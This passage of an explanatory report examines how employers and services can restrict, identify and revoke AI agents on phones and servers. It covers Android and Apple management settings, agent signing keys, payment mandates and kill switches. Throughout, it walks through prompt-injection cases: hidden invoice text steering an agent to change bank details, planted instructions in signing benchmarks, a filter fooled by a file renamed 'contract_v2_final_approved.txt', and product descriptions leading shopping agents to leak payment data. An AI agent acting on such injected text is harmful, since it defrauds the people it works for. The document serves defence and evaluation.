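Aura splits the work. A system agent interprets the user's request and makes a plan, but doesn't operate apps. Each app has an agent of its own, which can use only that app. All messages between them pass through a privileged component called the Agent Kernel, which makes four kinds of check:

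- It gives every agent a cryptographic identity, so an agent can't pose as the one belonging to the bank.
- It filters text from outside before any agent reads it.
- It tracks which information came from untrusted sources and compares the agent's steps with the user's original request.
- It intercepts high-impact actions for a decision and keeps a record of them on the phone.

The accounts clerk's fraudulent payment would have to get past several of these checks. The Kernel would mark the supplier's hidden text as untrusted, changing a bank account would not match the clerk's request to process invoices, and the approval would count as high-impact.

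| MobileSafetyBench result | Doubao | Aura |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk tasks completed | About 75% | 94.3% |
| Attacks that succeeded on high-risk tasks | About 40%, or over 50% | 4.4% |

The paper puts the success rate of attacks on Doubao at about 40% in its abstract and over 50% in its introduction. Aura's improvement is large on either figure, and it was also nearly ten times faster. But Zou and colleagues designed Aura themselves, and the two systems differ in many ways. Doubao had to interpret screens built for people, whereas Aura's agents exchange structured messages. This requires each app to have an agent, and after the events of December 2025 it's hard to assume that Tencent or Alibaba would supply one. About one attack in 23 still succeeded against Aura in the test, so it would still need a way to stop an agent that had gone wrong.

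### The Android 17 switch for screen automation

Android 17 reached Pixel phones in June 2026 with a framework for agents that automate apps and a way for administrators to turn it off. Bayton points out that Android blocks automation inside work profiles but allows it on fully managed phones until an administrator forbids it. An employer that owns its phones, and has the most control over them, therefore starts with less protection than one whose staff use work profiles on their own phones.

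The administrator forbids automation with a method called `setNearbyAppStreamingPolicy`. Google created it for a feature that shows an app from the phone on another device nearby, then reused it for agents. Both features run an app on a display other than the phone's own screen. But the method's name doesn't refer to agents, so an administrator who searches a management console for "agent" or "AI" may never find it.

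Because the same setting controls both app streaming and agent automation, an employer that turned off app streaming years ago will presumably find automation already off when its phones move to Android 17. An employer that wants to block agents today has to give up app streaming too. Google describes the method as disabling automation entirely, and doesn't mention allowing it for some apps or some agents. The clerk's employer can't use it to allow an agent in the calendar but block one in the payments app.

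How an employer controls this setting depends on its management software. Some products install their own management app on the phone, which can call Android's methods directly. Many others use the Android Management API. The employer's server sends Google a policy, and Google's app on the phone applies it. These products can use only the settings Google has added to the policy format.

In June 2026 Bayton wrote that the policy format had no field for agent automation or app functions. Bayton was wrong about app functions, because Google had announced an `appFunctions` field in its release notes for June 2025. By August 2026 Google's *REST Resource*, the reference for the format, also listed `nearbyAppStreaming`. That field doesn't appear in Google's monthly notes from October 2023 to April 2026, so it was probably new.

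The reference describes `nearbyAppStreaming` only as managing the streaming of apps to nearby devices, on Android 13 and later. It has three possible values:

- The user may choose whether to stream apps.
- The user may choose, but only to devices signed in to the same managed account. This is the default.
- Streaming is off.

Google's explanation of the middle value is about nearby devices, so it makes no sense for an agent, which runs on the phone itself. An employer that wants agents off should choose the last value.

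It is also unclear which part of the phone the field covers. Google's Android 17 page says administrators can disable automation on the personal side of a company-owned phone. The Android Management API reference says the field applies to the whole of a fully managed phone, or to the work profile on a phone that has one. If the reference is accurate, an employer using the API could turn off streaming in the work profile, where Android already blocks agents, but not on the personal side, where Android doesn't block them. The reference may predate the field's use for disabling automation. An employer can check by applying the policy to a test phone and asking Gemini to order a taxi.

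The same test could also show what happens to a session that is already running when the policy arrives. Google's description covers whether automation is allowed but doesn't mention sessions in progress. Until somebody has checked, the switch is best treated as a way to prevent agent sessions, not to interrupt them. The policy also has to reach the phone, with the same delays as any other management command.

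### Functions, accessibility services and screen content

Turning off screen automation leaves app functions available. In June 2025, Android 16 introduced a separate method to control them, `setAppFunctionsPolicy`. An administrator can use it to disable app functions altogether on a fully managed phone. On a phone with a work profile, it can stop personal apps from calling functions that work apps offer, according to Bayton's *New in Android 16 for enterprise*.

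The Android Management API divides this between two fields. `appFunctions` determines whether apps on a managed phone, or in the work profile, may offer functions, and it allows them by default. `crossProfileAppFunctions` determines whether personal apps can call the functions of work apps. If an administrator forbids functions in the first field but allows calls between profiles in the second, Google rejects the whole policy. An administrator hurrying to stop an agent could make this mistake and leave the phones running the old policy.

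Suppose the clerk uses an assistant on the personal side of her phone, and the payments app in her work profile offers an "approve payment" function. Android 17 prevents the assistant from tapping through the payments app, but only the cross-profile setting controls whether it can call the function. The `appFunctions` field can't let the assistant list invoices while blocking it from approving payments, so an employer that wants this restriction has to persuade the payments company to build it into the app.

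The same policy now affects assistants' access to data about the phone. In Android 17, authorised assistants can get this data through the AppFunctions system and use it to fit their answers to the circumstances. Google excludes data from work profiles, and administrators can block access by disabling app functions.

Administrators control accessibility services through a separate field, `permittedAccessibilityServices`, which contains a list of apps. If the field is unset, any accessibility service can run. If it lists apps, only their services and the ones built into the system can run, and an empty list leaves only the built-in ones. Setting the list would block both Ying and colleagues' agent and the malicious app that drew the false network message in the Tsinghua experiment, as long as neither app was on it.

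Unlike most settings, this one also affects the personal side of the phone when an employer applies it to a work profile, so the clerk's employer could prevent her from using an accessibility-based agent on a phone she owns. The setting would disable a screen reader or switch-control app she had installed because of a disability, too, unless the employer listed it. An employer that sends an empty list to every phone to block agents may therefore leave some staff unable to use their own phones.

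Another field, `assistContentPolicy`, dates from Android 15 and lets an administrator block "assist content" from reaching an assistant. Android can pass this content, which includes a screenshot and details of the open app, when a user calls up the assistant. Google introduced the setting to control Circle to Search, a feature that looks up whatever the user circles on the screen. It limits what an assistant can see more than what it can do, since an assistant without the screenshot could still call a function. The setting may not cover the screenshots an agent takes during its own automation session, because Google's description mentions only assist content.

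Together these fields give an employer a reasonably complete way to keep agents off a fully managed phone, but they are much less useful to an employer that wants agents to do some work. Each field switches off a route for the whole phone or profile, except the one for accessibility services, which lists the apps that may use them. None of the fields sets a limit such as €500 per invoice or requires the clerk to confirm a new account number.

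### Suspending, hiding and uninstalling the agent

An administrator who wants to stop a particular agent can take away its app. Android gives management software three ways to do this, which have different effects on a running process.

Suspending an app stops the user from opening it, hides its notifications and prevents it from showing windows or messages. Android doesn't guarantee that suspension also ends work already running in the background. It is therefore a poor way to stop an agent in the middle of a task, though it suits an employer that wants to keep staff out of an app for a while.

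Hiding goes further by making the app appear to the user to be gone. Android ends the app's processes but keeps the app and its data on the phone. Uninstalling also ends the processes but normally deletes the data. After an incident, hiding is usually better because it preserves the agent's history.

The Android Management API offers a similar choice under other names. An administrator can mark an app as `disabled`, which preserves its data, or set its installation type to `BLOCKED`, which uninstalls the app and prevents it from being installed again. Since June 2025, administrators have been able to change one app's entry without sending the rest of the list, which can contain up to 3,000 apps. This makes an emergency change quicker and less likely to damage something else.

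Some other settings in the same policy can get in the way:

- `uninstallAppsDisabled` stops users from removing apps. It also keeps apps on the phone after an administrator has deleted them from the policy's list.
- `installAppsDisabled` prevents the policy from changing which apps are available on a phone.
- Apps to which an administrator has assigned certain roles, such as security monitoring, can be exempt from suspension on Android 14 and later.
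- `userControlSettings` can stop the user from force-stopping an app or clearing its data.

Employers use the last of these to stop staff from shutting down security software. Applied to an agent, it would remove the quickest way to stop it, since the clerk could no longer end the process from the phone's settings. On phones locked to a single app, Android 11 and later remove the user's ability to end any app this way unless the administrator restores it.

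A preinstalled agent is harder to remove. Phones keep preinstalled apps in protected storage, so uninstalling one usually removes only its updates, and the administrator has to disable it instead. If the agent is part of the operating system, as Doubao was on the Nubia phone, disabling its visible app may not stop the component that generates screen taps.

The administrator also needs to know whether the order worked. Under a change Google announced in November 2023, a connected phone should report within about five minutes any event involving an app that the administrator has required or blocked. For apps that employees chose themselves, the target is 60 minutes, and Google describes both figures as best-effort. If the clerk installs a new agent from the Play Store at 9 a.m., her employer may not find out until 10, and by then the agent could have gone through all of the day's invoices.

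### What Apple lets administrators turn off

An ordinary iPhone app can't read another app's screen or tap its buttons, so administrators of iPhones have fewer ways for an agent to control the phone that they need to block. Their main concern is Apple's own software, which two management declarations cover on iOS 26.4 and later.

Apple's *IntelligenceSettings* turns off features one at a time. The example configuration has separate keys for writing tools, generated images, summaries and suggested replies in Mail, summaries in Safari, and transcription in Notes. Most of these features produce text or pictures and none operates another app, so turning them all off would do little to restrain an agent.

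Two of the keys force dictation and translation to run only on the device, though Apple has no general on-device-only setting. Another key turns off the Apple Intelligence report, where an owner can see the requests the phone has sent to Apple's servers. An employer that turns off the report loses a record that might help after an incident.

The most important setting for agents is `AllowSiriAI`, a key in Apple's *SiriSettings* declaration. In June 2026, an Apple product manager promised in a reply on the Apple Developer Forums that later test versions would add more management for Siri AI, and Apple's documentation now includes the key. The declaration dates from iOS 26.4, before Apple announced Siri AI, so Apple presumably added the key later. Separate keys turn off Siri entirely and block its use while the phone is locked.

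`AllowSiriAI` is either true or false. The example has no key that lets Siri AI answer questions but not act in apps, or act in the calendar but not in the payments app. To keep Siri AI from approving payments, the employer has to turn it off altogether or restrict the payments app itself, unless the payments company leaves approval out of the actions its app offers.

Both declarations work only on supervised iPhones, which in practice usually belong to the employer. Apple marks the declarations as unavailable under User Enrollment and under the broader device enrolment. An employer that has put a clerk's own iPhone under device enrolment therefore can't use them to turn off Siri AI, even though it can erase the entire phone.

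Without an equivalent of the default block in Android work profiles, an employer whose staff use their own iPhones would have to rely on the separation between work and personal data, and on what the developers of its work apps have chosen to expose to Siri.

### Containment on Windows and data rules on phones

In 2026, the most detailed controls over agents are on Windows PCs. Microsoft's Intune manages both computers and phones, and Microsoft's *A guide to governing local AI agents with Intune* (17 November 2026) shows how much the agent controls on the two have diverged.

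On Windows 11, a developer can run each of an agent's tasks inside a Microsoft Execution Container, which limits the files and network connections that the task can use. The administrator sets a ceiling in Intune. It can deny the agent a folder, let it read the folder, or let it both read and write, and it can allow or refuse network access. The process then works like this:

1. The agent asks Windows for a container with certain permissions.
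2. Windows compares the request with the employer's ceiling.
3. If the request is within the ceiling, Windows creates the container.
4. If it isn't, Windows refuses and tells the agent enough for it to make a smaller request.

In Microsoft's example, an agent can work on a project's code but can't open a folder of passwords. Windows enforces the container's limits independently of the agent, so text that hijacks the model doesn't change them. The main limitation is that containers only cover agents whose developers build in support for them. The first two are command-line coding tools, GitHub Copilot CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI.

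The guide's option for phones is app protection policies, which control how work data moves in and out of an app on iOS or Android. An administrator can limit copying and pasting, block saving to personal storage, require a PIN and set conditions for opening the app. The policies work even on phones the employer doesn't manage, which helps staff who use their own. But they work only in apps whose makers have built in Microsoft's software, so an administrator first has to check whether a given AI app supports them.

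An app protection policy restricts data, so it might stop the clerk from pasting an invoice into a private chatbot. It would not stop an agent from opening the payments app and pressing "approve", because that action doesn't require any work data to leave a protected app.

The difference exists partly because a coding agent on a PC does most of its damage through files and network connections, which Windows can restrict. Phones already separate each app's files from every other app's, but a phone agent gets around this by using the apps as their owner would, which folder rules don't prevent. A comparable limit for phones would have to specify which apps an agent may open and which buttons it must not press. Android already tracks which apps belong to a Computer Control session, so letting employers restrict that list seems feasible, but the published settings don't include this option.

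Microsoft's tools for finding agents also mainly cover computers. Microsoft says its Defender security software can discover more than 20 types of local agent on managed Windows and macOS devices and block malicious activity as it happens. Intune's inventory, which the guide recommends for tracing how an agent got onto a device, covers apps installed on Windows 10 and 11.

Even on Windows, employers can miss agents. Intune's inventory lists installed apps, and one app may host several agents. Microsoft also offers a policy, still in preview, that marks a PC as non-compliant if it contains a forbidden app. The employer's other systems can then refuse that PC access to company resources until the employee removes the app, even if the agent isn't running. But the policy doesn't yet let administrators select editor extensions, standalone programs or packages from npm (a public code library),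 and many coding agents come in those forms.

Refusing access to company systems would be a useful model for phones, because it doesn't depend on stopping the agent. The payments service could refuse any phone that had a forbidden agent on it, whether or not the phone had received an order to stop the agent. The service would need a reliable list of what was on the phone. An employer can get that list from a fully managed phone, but generally not from the personal side of an employee's own phone.

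### Settings inside the AI companies' own apps

An employer can also send settings to the agent's app itself. On Android, these settings are called managed configurations. The app's maker publishes a list of the settings the app accepts, each with a type such as true or false, a number or a choice from a menu. The administrator fills in the values, and the phone passes them to the app. The administrator can't add a setting such as "ask before every purchase" if the app's maker hasn't provided one.

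Anthropic and OpenAI have both built such controls for their coding agents on computers. Administrators can install settings for Claude Code and Codex that users can't override, for example to stop anyone from running the agent without approval prompts. A phone app from the same company doesn't automatically inherit these settings. An employer has to check which settings the phone app accepts, and should check again after updates, since the maker can add or drop a setting at any time.

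The agent's own software enforces these settings, which is safer than writing a rule into the model's instructions. But that software belongs to the company whose agent the employer is trying to restrain, and a single fault in it could disable both the agent's own safeguards and the employer's limit. For actions such as approving payments, it makes sense to use the app's settings to reduce mistakes and to put the firm limit in the operating system or at the payments company.

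## Giving agents their own signing keys, 2026

Even a firm limit at the payments service is hard to apply if the agent signs in as the clerk. The service can't distinguish the agent's requests from hers, and cutting off the agent cuts her off too. In 2026 researchers and companies proposed giving agents their own signing keys, so that a service could recognise an agent, restrict it and revoke its access without affecting the user's.

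### Copied passwords and tokens

Most of the evidence that agents need their own keys comes from programmers' computers, where agents have been in use longer than on phones. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes the 2025 "s1ngularity" attack, in which somebody published malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building software. The code collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, and it used the AI tools already installed there to help search. The passwords and tokens were in ordinary files that any program could read, and many such credentials work from any computer.

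Ganesan also cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Of these, 88% needed a credential and 53% relied on fixed keys or tokens. Only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard way to give an app limited access without handing over a password.

Phones are better protected against this kind of theft, because one app normally can't read another's files, but that doesn't help if the owner types her password into the agent's app. NIST, the US standards agency, has seen people overshare credentials with their agents, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*.

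### The misled signer

Binding the key to the device would prevent an attacker from copying it, but secure hardware signs whatever the agent sends it. If the supplier's hidden text leads the clerk's agent to request a signature on the wrong payment, the chip produces a valid one, so the attacker can exploit the key without stealing it.

In *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, Sambrook and Sovio (2026) measured how much protection a hardware keystore gives by itself. They let agents request signatures from a keystore that never reveals its keys, switched off all other safeguards and planted instructions in the documents the agents read. The agents signed a document of the attacker's choosing in 18 of 108 trials.

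Sambrook and Sovio, who did the work at a Huawei laboratory in Helsinki, then put a series of checks in front of the key. Their system has five layers:

1. **Identity.** The agent and the keystore register beforehand. Unregistered software can't request a signature.
2. **Session.** Each conversation gets a short-lived token containing the agent's identity, a limit on the number of signatures and the user's exact request. The system records the request before the agent reads anything from outside, and the agent can't change it later.
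3. **Fixed rules.** Ordinary code checks that the agent may use this tool, that it has signatures left and that the document matches a hash the user committed in advance. It also marks the session if the agent has fetched outside content.
4. **Model-based filter.** A second language model compares the user's request with the proposed action and answers "approve", "block" or "unsure".
5. **Hardware.** The keystore signs and returns only the signature.

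The committed hash provides most of the protection. Before the agent starts, the user or a trusted program calculates the hash of the document to be signed and registers it through a channel the agent can't use. If the agent later submits anything else, the hashes differ and the software rejects the request in under a millisecond, regardless of how the attacker persuaded the agent.

Often nobody can calculate the hash in advance because the document doesn't exist yet. For example, if a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug and sign the result, the agent has to write the fix first. In such cases the system asks a person, even if the filter has approved the request. It also asks a person if the filter is unsure or the session is marked for outside content, and it refuses the request if nobody answers in time.

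### Results with and without a committed hash

The main test used AgentDojo, a public benchmark of prompt injections. Sambrook and Sovio combined three tasks with four attacker goals and ran each combination four times on each of three models, for a total of 144 trials. Without the protections, 18.1% of the attacks succeeded, compared with none when all five layers and a committed hash were used. With the protections on, the models completed all ten legitimate tasks they attempted.

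The 18.1% depends heavily on the set-up. Sambrook and Sovio told the models to follow every instruction without refusing, and they left out a fourth model against which only one attack in 48 succeeded. In a quarter of the trials, the attacker tried to read the key itself, and the unprotected agent had it in a plain file instead of a keystore. The 0% is more reliable, because a substituted document can't match the committed hash whichever model is running. When the attack was in a tool's description, 17 of 18 attacks succeeded against two of the models without the hash, and none did with it.

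The results without a committed hash are harder to interpret. When the user had only told the agent to sign whatever needed signing, attacks succeeded in 86.7% of trials on one model and 100% on another. Requiring human approval reduced both rates to zero, but no person reviewed the requests. The system counted an attack as blocked when the approval request timed out, and the test software automatically approved requests in the legitimate trials. The experiment therefore shows that the system stops to ask for approval, but not that a person would spot the fraud.

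The filter would have been a poor substitute for that person. Sambrook and Sovio tested it alone, with a user who had asked for a signature on `contract.txt`. No attack succeeded in 60 trials when the attacker substituted `appendix_b.txt`. But the filter approved the substitute in all 60 trials when the attacker named it `contract_v2_final_approved.txt`, and attacks succeeded about as often as with no filter.

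The filter failed because it doesn't receive the document itself. Sambrook and Sovio give it only details such as the file's name, size and part of its hash, so that text in the document can't manipulate it. The filter therefore relies mainly on the name, which an attacker can choose. They keep it because it catches clumsy attacks, which saves people some interruptions, but no guarantee in their design depends on it.

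All the attack trials used a software imitation of a keystore. Sambrook and Sovio also connected the system to a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip found in many PCs, but only to check that it worked and measure its speed. A signature took about 341 milliseconds on the chip, compared with about 1 millisecond in software. When 20 agents shared the chip, 67 of 100 requests failed, nearly all because their sessions expired while they waited.

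The tests did not include a phone. The hash comparison should work equally well on one, since it happens before the request reaches the chip. It is less clear where the checking software would go. An agent that operates the screen must not be able to change the committed hash or press "approve" itself, and the design assumes that nobody has compromised the core of the operating system.

Sambrook and Sovio suggest extending the idea to payments by committing the amount and recipient before the agent reads an invoice. This would have stopped the fraud against the clerk's employer. But the clerk gave the agent the job of reading the invoices, so she doesn't know the amounts beforehand. She does know which accounts her suppliers use, and a mandate can fix those accounts while leaving the amounts open up to a limit.

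### Passkeys adapted for agents

Ganesan's Agent Authenticator (November 2026) combines mandates with device-bound keys. It is based on passkeys, which replace passwords with a separate key pair for each website. The browser determines which site a passkey is for, so a fake site can't get a login for the real one. An agent can't use passkeys on its own because every sign-in requires a gesture from a person.

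In Ganesan's design, a program called the authenticator runs separately from the agent and asks secure hardware to sign for it. The agent never receives a key. The design uses four kinds:

| Key | Where it is | What it does | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approver key | In the person's own passkey | Signs mandates and approvals | Long-term |
| Authenticator identity key | Secure hardware | Identifies the authenticator | Life of the device |
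| Agent credential key | Secure hardware, one for each agent and service | Signs the agent's requests | Until the mandate expires or somebody revokes the key |
| Evidence key | Secure hardware | Signs the records | Replaced at regular intervals |

The authenticator converts each manufacturer's attestation into one of four assurance levels. Level 0 is a software key, and level 1 is a keystore without hardware isolation. Level 2 is dedicated secure hardware, such as Apple's Secure Enclave or Android's StrongBox. Level 3, which some cloud servers can reach, also isolates the agent's code. A service can then require "level 2 and human approval" without interpreting every attestation format. Ganesan doesn't assign a level to the TEE that many Android phones use, so services would have to choose one themselves.

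A mandate names the agent's key, the services the agent may use, the actions it may take and the actions that need approval each time. It also sets a minimum assurance level and an expiry date. The person can sign the mandate with an existing passkey, without any change, because the passkey signs the mandate's hash in place of the usual login challenge.

### One payment request

Suppose the clerk signs a mandate for the payments service. Her agent may approve invoices of up to €500 to accounts on file. Larger payments need fresh approval, and the agent may not change an account number. When the supplier's hidden text leads the agent to request a new account number, the authenticator refuses and records the refusal. The agent then asks to pay €4,200 to the supplier's existing account:

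1. The runtime, the software that launched the agent and controls its network connections, reads the payments service's address from the live connection. The agent can't supply a different one.
2. The payments service sends a challenge.
3. The authenticator checks the mandate. It covers this service and this action and hasn't expired, but the amount requires fresh approval.
4. The authenticator sends a summary of the payment to the clerk's laptop. She approves it with her passkey, which signs the hash of this one request, so nobody can reuse her approval for another payment.
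5. The agent's key signs the request, the mandate's hash, the assurance level, a counter and a flag showing that a person approved. The authenticator adds a record.
6. The payments service checks the signature, mandate, counter and approval, and confirms that nobody has revoked the key. It then issues a short-lived access token that works only with that key.

An invoice for €300 would skip the fourth step.

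Ganesan includes approval on a second device mainly for people whose agent runs in the cloud, but it also helps when the agent runs on a phone. Software that controls the phone's screen, or draws a false message over it as in the Tsinghua experiment, can't change what the laptop shows. The clerk would need her laptop with her on the train, though, or would have to approve on the phone and accept the greater risk.

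A misled agent can still do anything the mandate allows. A dishonest supplier whose account is on file could send a false invoice for €450, and the agent could pay it without asking anybody.

### Records, heartbeats and revocation

The authenticator records the agent, mandate, action and outcome whenever it signs or refuses a request. The records form a hash chain and are signed with the evidence key. Since the agent doesn't write them, an attacker can't keep a record out just by misleading the agent. Each signed request also includes the latest hash in the chain, so every service the agent uses gets evidence that can reveal later changes to the records.

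A heartbeat, a signed message sent at intervals, shows that the authenticator is still running. An administrator can stop the authenticator, but this leaves a gap in the heartbeats. A phone without signal would presumably leave a gap too, unless the authenticator stored its heartbeats and sent them later. The records are also weaker evidence for actions that need no credential, such as editing a file. The runtime can report these actions, but Ganesan labels these reports separately because they come from the agent's own software.

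An agent's key can be revoked if the mandate expires, an administrator withdraws the key, the phone fails a new attestation, or the chain of records breaks. A counter that fails to rise also triggers revocation, because it suggests somebody has cloned the key. The authenticator can receive revocation signals from a company's login system and destroy the matching keys, but only while the phone is online.

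Ganesan has not built a full version of the design and reports no measurements. Ganesan's claim that it would have blocked the s1ngularity theft is plausible, because there would have been no credentials on disk to collect, but untested. The design also does not cover attackers who control the operating system.

The paper is about laptops and cloud servers, and discusses phones mainly as a place to approve requests. A phone version would probably have to come from the operating-system maker, because an ordinary app can't launch and supervise another company's agent.

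A separate key identifies an agent only when the agent sends its own requests to a service. If the agent instead taps "approve" in the payments app, the request still appears to come from the clerk, so an employer that relied on agent keys would also have to block screen automation in that app.

### Signed payment mandates

Payment companies have done the most to turn mandates into standards. Google published its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025 and version 0.2 in April 2026. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* splits the authorisation of a purchase into two mandates. The merchant verifies the checkout mandate, which covers what the agent may buy, and the companies handling the payment verify the payment mandate, which covers how the agent may pay.

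If the buyer is present, she approves the final basket herself. If she isn't, the agent uses its own key:

1. The buyer approves limits, such as a maximum price, in "open" mandates that also contain the agent's public key.
2. The agent chooses the goods, and the merchant signs the resulting basket.
3. The agent signs "closed" mandates for that exact basket.
4. The merchant and the payment companies check that the closed mandates stay within the limits of the open ones.

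The buyer gives her approval on a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary code without a language model. But the specification also accepts mandates signed by an approved agent provider in place of the buyer, so a valid mandate may depend on trusting the company that supplies the agent. The main specification also doesn't require the agent's key to be stored in secure hardware.

AP2's designers expect attackers to mislead agents. The protocol's security document, quoted in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026), calls preventing prompt injection "infeasible" and relies on the limits in the mandates to contain the damage. Louck, Dvir and Stulman found that, of AP2's two sample agents, the one for buyers who are present sets no limits. The accompanying software treats an empty list of limits as satisfied.

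The researchers then planted text in product descriptions and tested the Gemini models that the sample agents use by default. In 90% of trials, the agent looked up another customer's payment details, and in 56% it assembled a basket that differed from what the buyer had seen. In 73.3%, a single factual claim, such as one about stock, led it to choose a more expensive product. The signatures were valid throughout. The factual claim is the hardest of these attacks to defend against because it contains no command that a model could learn to refuse.

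Louck and colleagues' defence blocked the lookups and the altered baskets without rejecting any legitimate purchases. It couldn't block the more expensive product, which was a real item at its listed price. Instead, it prompted the buyer to confirm the extra spending, though a budget stated in advance makes that step unnecessary.

The weakness predates version 0.2. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) had already pointed out that AP2's mandates protect a transaction but not the reasoning that leads to it. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues catalogued 48 threats to version 0.2 and rated eight as high risk in at least one type of deployment. They built their own test system because they found no complete public deployment of AP2.

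American Express published a similar framework on 13 October 2026. The customer approves instructions such as the merchant and the maximum budget. Instead of the card number, the agent receives a payment credential linked to those instructions. ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026) reported that the framework had no live integrations yet. American Express also plans to cover some losses from agents' errors, but may refuse claims where the instruction was subjective, such as a request for the "best" product. Mandates have the same limitation because a service can enforce only terms it can check.

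At least one related product, x401, is in use. The identity company Proof launched it in October 2026, and it gives the agent no signing key. The agent sends a request to the owner's digital wallet, which shows her the terms on her own device and signs them if she approves. If the agent then changes the amount or recipient, the signature becomes invalid, according to the company's announcement in PYMNTS's *Proof launches x401 so AI agents can prove who they represent*. According to the same announcement, Amazon had blocked Meta's Muse assistant from its marketplace a few weeks earlier, much as Chinese apps had blocked Doubao.

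### FIDO and the internet drafts

The FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, is trying to turn some of these schemes into common standards. On 28 April 2026 it announced a working group on how agents sign in and act for people (FIDO Alliance, 2026). Members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair the group, according to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026), and members from Mastercard and Visa chair a second group on payments.

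Google has given AP2 to the payments group, and Mastercard has contributed Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google. Kaushik, FIDO's chief technology officer, says that AP2 sets out how people give consent and that Verifiable Intent lets banks and merchants check it afterwards. The FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes both groups' specifications as still in development. EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for payment cards, is seeking comments on its own draft framework.

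*AAuth Bootstrap Guidance* (Hardt, 2026) gives more specific guidance for phones. It explains how an agent obtains an identity under AAuth, a proposed protocol that gives each agent its own. On a phone, the agent's app creates a durable key in the Secure Enclave or StrongBox and a temporary key in ordinary memory. The app signs with the durable key only when it renews its token with the agent's provider. It signs everyday requests with the temporary key, which it replaces at each renewal.

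A thief who copies the temporary key can use it only until the token expires. Malicious code inside the app is worse, because it can use the durable key to renew the token until the provider revokes the agent's registration. Hardt's arrangement avoids using slow hardware for ordinary requests, but the signature a payments service receives comes from a key that somebody could have copied.

Hardt leaves attestation optional and writes that most consumer providers don't require it. The guidance is an informational internet draft, a working document with no force as a standard. The May 2026 version was due to expire on 7 November.

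### How much one key should cover

The designs also differ in how much a single key covers, which determines what an employer disables by revoking it.

*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes a registry in which one piece of hardware can support at most one identity per section. The limit is meant to make fraud expensive, because anyone who wants a thousand hardware-backed identities has to buy a thousand devices. Two agents on the clerk's phone would have to share an identity, or one would have to register at a lower, software-only level. This is also an individual's draft, and the April version was due to expire on 16 October. Hardt recommends one identity for each installation of an agent, and Ganesan wants a separate key for each agent at each service.

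| One key for each | Design | What one revocation disables | What keeps working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device | Drake | Every agent on the phone that uses the key | Agents on the owner's other devices |
| Agent | Hardt | One agent at every service | Other agents on the phone |
| Agent and service | Ganesan | One agent at one service | The same agent at other services |

A key for the whole device is useful if the clerk's employer knows that an agent on her phone is approving false payments but not which one. Revoking it stops every agent, including those she needs for other work. If each agent has its own key, the employer can stop the one that read the supplier's email and leave the others running.

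Separate keys for each service allow the smallest intervention, but that may not be enough. If the employer revokes only the payments key, the misled agent can still read the clerk's mail and send it elsewhere. Three agents that each use five services would have 15 keys, and somebody revoking them in a hurry might miss one.

Ganesan's arrangement still seems the best default, as long as the employer can revoke all of an agent's keys together. Ganesan provides for this by linking the authenticator to the company's login system. Separate keys are also better for privacy. Hardt acknowledges that if an agent uses the same identity everywhere, services can track it by comparing records. Separate keys make this harder, though Ganesan warns that services might still link them through the hardware's attestations.

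Under Hardt's scheme, a reinstalled app counts as a new agent with a new key, so the employer also has to stop it from registering again.

### The cost of asking too often

All of these designs ask a person to decide when the rules can't. If they ask too often, people stop reading the requests. Sambrook and Sovio call this approval fatigue, and their prototype doesn't limit how many requests it sends. At FIDO's 2026 conference, NIST's Ryan Galluzzo warned of "consent exhaustion", according to Biometric Update.

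Suppose the clerk has 40 invoices each morning, four of them for more than €500. An agent that asks about every payment sends her 40 requests, and a fraudulent one looks much like the other 39. Spending 20 seconds on each would take her over 13 minutes and remove much of the benefit of having an agent. Under the €500 mandate, she gets four requests and can reasonably check each account number.

An attacker who knows the limit can also keep each payment below it. Ten false invoices for €490 each would cost her employer €4,900 without triggering a request for approval. A mandate therefore needs a limit on total spending as well as on each payment. Aviv and colleagues list this among the security requirements for AP2 mandates that cover several purchases.

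Committing a hash in advance avoids the problem for documents that already exist, because the person decides once, before the agent has read anything that could mislead it. For everything else, the designs depend on people noticing a bad request. Ganesan's authenticator displays exactly what the person is about to sign, but Ganesan acknowledges that only user studies can show whether people read such requests carefully.

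## Stopping the same agent on a phone and in the cloud

A payments service can refuse an agent's requests wherever the agent runs, but the other ways of stopping the agent differ between a phone and a server. Suppose the accounts clerk's employer moves her invoice agent to a cloud server, where it reads the same mail and approves the same payments. An administrator could end the agent's process, disable its identity or revoke its tokens, and the model's provider could withdraw the model.

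### Ending the process and disabling the identity

Ending an agent's process in the cloud may not fully stop the agent, even though the server is always connected and the employer controls it. A hosting platform may run several copies of an agent, and stopping one leaves the others working. Requests already in progress may also finish. According to MuleSoft, which sells software for connecting business systems, stopping an agent caught in a loop usually means redeploying the entire runtime, which presumably interrupts every other agent on it. MuleSoft sells a tool that can stop a single request, session or agent, so it has a reason to portray the alternatives unfavorably.

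A platform can also restart a stopped agent with the same credentials, so the administrator has to disable its identity too. Okta, whose software manages logins for companies, lets customers register AI agents and disable them with what it calls a kill switch. The administrator manually deactivates the agent's record, the application linked to it, and the authorization server that issues the agent's tokens. The agent then can't get new tokens, but its existing ones work until they expire unless the administrator revokes them separately.

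Suspicious behaviour doesn't trigger this switch. Okta advises customers who need a fast response to set up monitoring alerts and keep written instructions for their staff. Okta promised in an announcement that it could "instantly revoke all access tokens" if an agent strayed from its task, but Okta's support instructions are a better guide to what an administrator should expect.

Okta has a faster method for agents that reach their tools through its Agent Gateway. The gateway checks the agent's identity and the employer's policy, then supplies a short-lived credential for the tool. After an administrator deactivates the agent, the gateway refuses its requests even if its token hasn't expired. The cutoff usually takes seconds, according to Okta's release note of 2 December, reproduced in Releasebot's *Okta Identity Engine Updates & Release Notes* (2026). By then, Okta had released the feature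 only to its preview environment. The gateway can't block a request that doesn't pass through it, so an agent with its own login to the payments service could bypass it.

### Why revoked tokens keep working

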